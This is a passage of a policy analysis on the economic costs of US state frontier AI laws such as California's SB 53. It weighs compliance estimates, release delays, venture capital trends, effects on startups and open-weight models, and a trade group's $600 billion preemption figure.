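That is about 0.1 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. The method is weak because the language models had no company records to work from. Rinehart thinks their disagreement shows how unpredictable the law could be, but it may only show that language models are bad at this task. An earlier post from the same think tank, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable." But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only about 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties.

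The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used a more conventional method. The nonprofit, which wanted stricter rules, priced the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it added up three costs:

- five extra staff for a little over five months, at San Francisco salaries: €644,000
- outside evaluations: €410,000
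- documentation and quality management: €360,000

The total compliance cost is about €1.4 million, which The Future Society puts at 0.07 percent of the roughly €2 billion needed to build such a model. That percentage understates the burden, because most of the €2 billion pays for chips and other hardware that the company can reuse for later models. If a developer rented the computing power for $100 million, compliance would add about 1.5 percent.

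The EU eventually adopted different rules, and its code of practice for developers has no cost estimate. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* quotes only the code's remark that handling systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources." It also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that estimate is for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring software. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged even the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies.

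The largest developers already did much of what SB 53 requires, so it probably costs them less than these figures. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a developer whose system cards already contain the required information would satisfy the rule on transparency reports. The new costs are mainly for legal review, confidential summaries of internal risk, and systems for handling incidents and employees' complaints.

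### Delayed releases

Delaying a model's release can cost its developer far more than compliance paperwork. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, each week of delay costs about $192 million in revenue, more than 300 times the highest estimate of the cost of complying with the RAISE Act.

SB 53 requires no waiting period or official approval before a release. It could delay a model only if the company had not finished its transparency report, or if the tests it committed to in its own framework took longer than expected. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro within two months of the law taking effect. The complaint about OpenAI was that it had released its model too soon. The voluntary federal program could cause more delay, because it gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners get it.

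SB 53 did not require the best-known slowdown of 2026, OpenAI's pause in some of its training and its slower work on Astra.

A delay can also be worthwhile if the developer uses it to fix something dangerous. The Next Web reports that 1,134 AI insiders asked Washington in July for a way to slow the AI race. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee, said that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down and doubted that xAI would do so voluntarily. A company that waits alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If a law makes them all wait, each company loses less, although the public still gets the models later.

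### Leaving California

SB 53 has no exemption for companies based elsewhere, so a developer can't escape it by moving its headquarters to Texas. To avoid the law, the developer would at least have to stop offering its models in California. A company with $500 million in revenue that earned a tenth of it there would give up $50 million a year in revenue to avoid a burden of perhaps $1 million.

The most dire predictions were about SB 1047. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes Google's warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. More than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator wrote that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech." Newsom vetoed the bill, so these predictions were never tested.

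Companies sometimes withhold products because of regulation. In 2024 Meta kept some Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. But the main issue was the use of personal data for training, which SB 53 does not restrict. No frontier developer is known to have left California or withheld a model there because of SB 53.

Investment data also show no sign of an exodus. California companies raised $366 billion in venture capital in roughly the first eight months of 2026, nearly twice the state's previous full-year record, according to Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026). Half went to OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. Government Technology's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn't Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026) says California received around 90 percent of the national total, but also that it raised three times as much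 as all the other states combined, which implies about 75 percent. By either figure, California's share has grown since the law took effect.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's share of US venture dollars | 46.9% | 54.2% | 62% | 85% (first quarter) |
| California's share of US venture deals | 29.1% | 31.7% | 31.5% | No figure |

The annual figures come from Axios (2026), and the figure for early 2026 from Fox (2026), in *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?*.

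### Why the boom proves little

California's share of venture dollars was rising well before SB 53, and the boom is national. PitchBook (2026) counts $412.7 billion in US venture deals in the first half of the year, nearly 30 percent more than in all of 2025. AI companies received 86 percent of that money. Very large deals account for almost all of the growth. Deals under $100 million totaled $51.4 billion, an annual rate of about $103 billion, compared with roughly $106 billion in 2025.

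There is also no good comparison group, because SB 53 covers frontier developers in every state. Comparing California with Texas can show whether companies moved, but not whether the law slowed all of them a little.

Venture capital totals would not reveal a small effect anyway. If SB 53 had reduced California's venture capital by 1 percent, the loss would have been about $3.7 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in the spring, so the timing of one deal could hide a loss many times larger. Investors were also watching a proposed tax on California's billionaires, which was on the November ballot.

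An opponent could cite other figures for the opposite conclusion, but they don't show that the laws caused harm. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted in the past* (2026) tracks the earliest investments in startups on its platform. New York's share fell from 14.8 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8.6 percent a year later, while California's rose from 42.9 to 52 percent. Blaming the RAISE Act for New York's decline, which came months before the law takes effect, would also mean crediting SB 53 with California's gains, and neither claim is plausible. Fox reports that California has lost 11 percent of its technology jobs since August 2022, but that decline began three years before Newsom signed SB 53.

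The data rule out a mass departure of AI companies or investors, which is unsurprising because the law mostly requires companies to publish documents.

### Do the laws protect big companies?

Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that companies with large legal departments can cope with many state laws, while startups with little capital can't. The magazine suggests this is why Anthropic wants regulation.

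The objection is sound in general. Many compliance costs don't shrink with the company, so they weigh more heavily on small developers. The Future Society estimated that complying with the EU draft would have cost 0.07 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations but 1.34 percent for one trained with 10^24, about 19 times the share. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of the apps in Google's store off the market and cut the number of new apps by half.

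Some American startups have similar complaints. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes PerceptIn, which went out of business in late 2025. Compliance had cost it more than $344,000 per deployment project, over twice what it spent on research and development. But the state rules the article goes on to criticize cover hiring software and other high-risk uses of AI, not frontier models.

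The GDPR covers small businesses that handle personal data, whereas the frontier laws leave out almost all small AI companies. The few companies that train a frontier model but have less than $500 million in revenue avoid the expensive duties, and a company that can pay for such a training run can afford a short report. Training costs are a much bigger barrier to competition. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on licensing frontier AI, put them at around $100 million and rising, too much for most firms.

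The laws could still affect small firms indirectly. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the Illinois act will change contracts with AI vendors and the checks customers make before buying. If customers start demanding the same documents from every vendor, a startup may have to produce them even though no law requires it to. There is little evidence of such indirect effects so far, and PitchBook projects that more than 10,000 companies, a record, will raise their first venture round in 2026.

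The laws can also help smaller companies, which may be harmed by a larger developer's mistakes. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents, The Next Web reports.

### Open-weight models

A law would seriously harm open-weight development if it banned the release of weights, made developers responsible for what strangers did with them, or required a way to shut down every copy. SB 1047 came closest, because it would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified versions were not dangerous. None of the three enacted laws does any of this. A company can publish the weights of a frontier model as long as it also publishes the transparency report and follows its own framework.

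There is little evidence of how SB 53 has affected the release of open models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in August that open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind closed ones. So good open models are still available, but that doesn't show whether American companies would have released more of them without SB 53.

Stricter rules could hurt American open-weight developers badly. People who download a model can often remove its safeguards, so open-weight models might all fail a state standard that required safeguards to survive tampering. Chinese developers might ignore the standard and keep releasing their models. California's November plan would therefore need a separate rule for open-weight models, perhaps a test of how much a model adds to what people can already download.

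### The $600 billion estimate

The most quoted figure for the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that blocking state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, with $39 billion from lower contractor costs and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

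The tax figure starts with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. For that year, the calculation is:

1.5% × $43.9 trillion = $659 billion in extra GDP

17.3% × $659 billion = $114 billion in extra federal revenue

Adding the smaller amounts for earlier years brings the total to $561 billion. But Penn Wharton forecast AI's whole effect on the economy, and CCIA attributes all of it to preemption, which amounts to assuming that AI would add nothing to GDP if states kept their laws. If preemption accounted for a fifth of AI's contribution, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion, and if it accounted for 2 percent, about $11 billion.

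The $39 billion estimate is based on an assumption that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20 percent among professional services firms. The trade group offers no measurement to support the 20 percent figure.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated savings of up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in tax revenue. The tax estimate nearly tripled in the November version, even though that version used a lower forecast of AI's effect on growth. The May version assumed a flat $120 billion in extra GDP every year, while the November version assumed the gain would grow from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035. Neither version measures how much state laws slow AI adoption.

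Very little of the estimate concerns frontier laws. It counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, from a list last updated on July 10, before the governors of California, New York and Illinois had signed their frontier laws. The costs it describes, such as building different features for each state or being unable to use the same tool in offices in different states, come mostly from rules on how businesses use AI. Publishing a safety framework doesn't require a company to change how its model works from state to state.

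Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output. That law addressed discrimination rather than frontier models, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect.

### Audits, licenses and shutdown powers

Experience with SB 53 is little guide to the effects of stricter rules, because they would slow companies down in different ways. Even AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point," arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

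Audits like Illinois's mainly cost money. If one cost $2 million a year, including staff time and the state's fee, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The auditor can't block a release, so the risk of delay is small. Nobody will have real figures until after the requirement begins in 2028.

A license is different because the company has to wait for permission. If a review took 60 days, the developer of the $10 billion model would lose about $1.6 billion in revenue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) examines a related approach, in which a developer must present a structured, evidence-based argument that its model is safe enough. It says this would cost each developer more, but predicts that only a few well-funded companies would be covered and that a regulator with so few cases could review them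 promptly. Prompt review would depend on how many qualified reviewers the state can hire, and California has not yet licensed any verifiers.

A shutdown power costs little until it is used, apart from the work of building and testing the controls, but a mistaken order could be very expensive. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose almost $1 billion if it had to turn everything off for a week. With a 2 percent chance of such a mistake each year, the expected loss is about $19 million a year, not counting customers who leave because they no longer trust the service.

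Legislators can design the rules to reduce this delay. Testing during training, as California's November plan proposes, would leave less to do when the model is finished. A deadline for the verifier's decision could also help, but the law would have to specify what happens when the verifier misses it. If the company may then release the model, an understaffed verifier could let a dangerous one through. If the company must keep waiting, the deadline wouldn't limit the delay.
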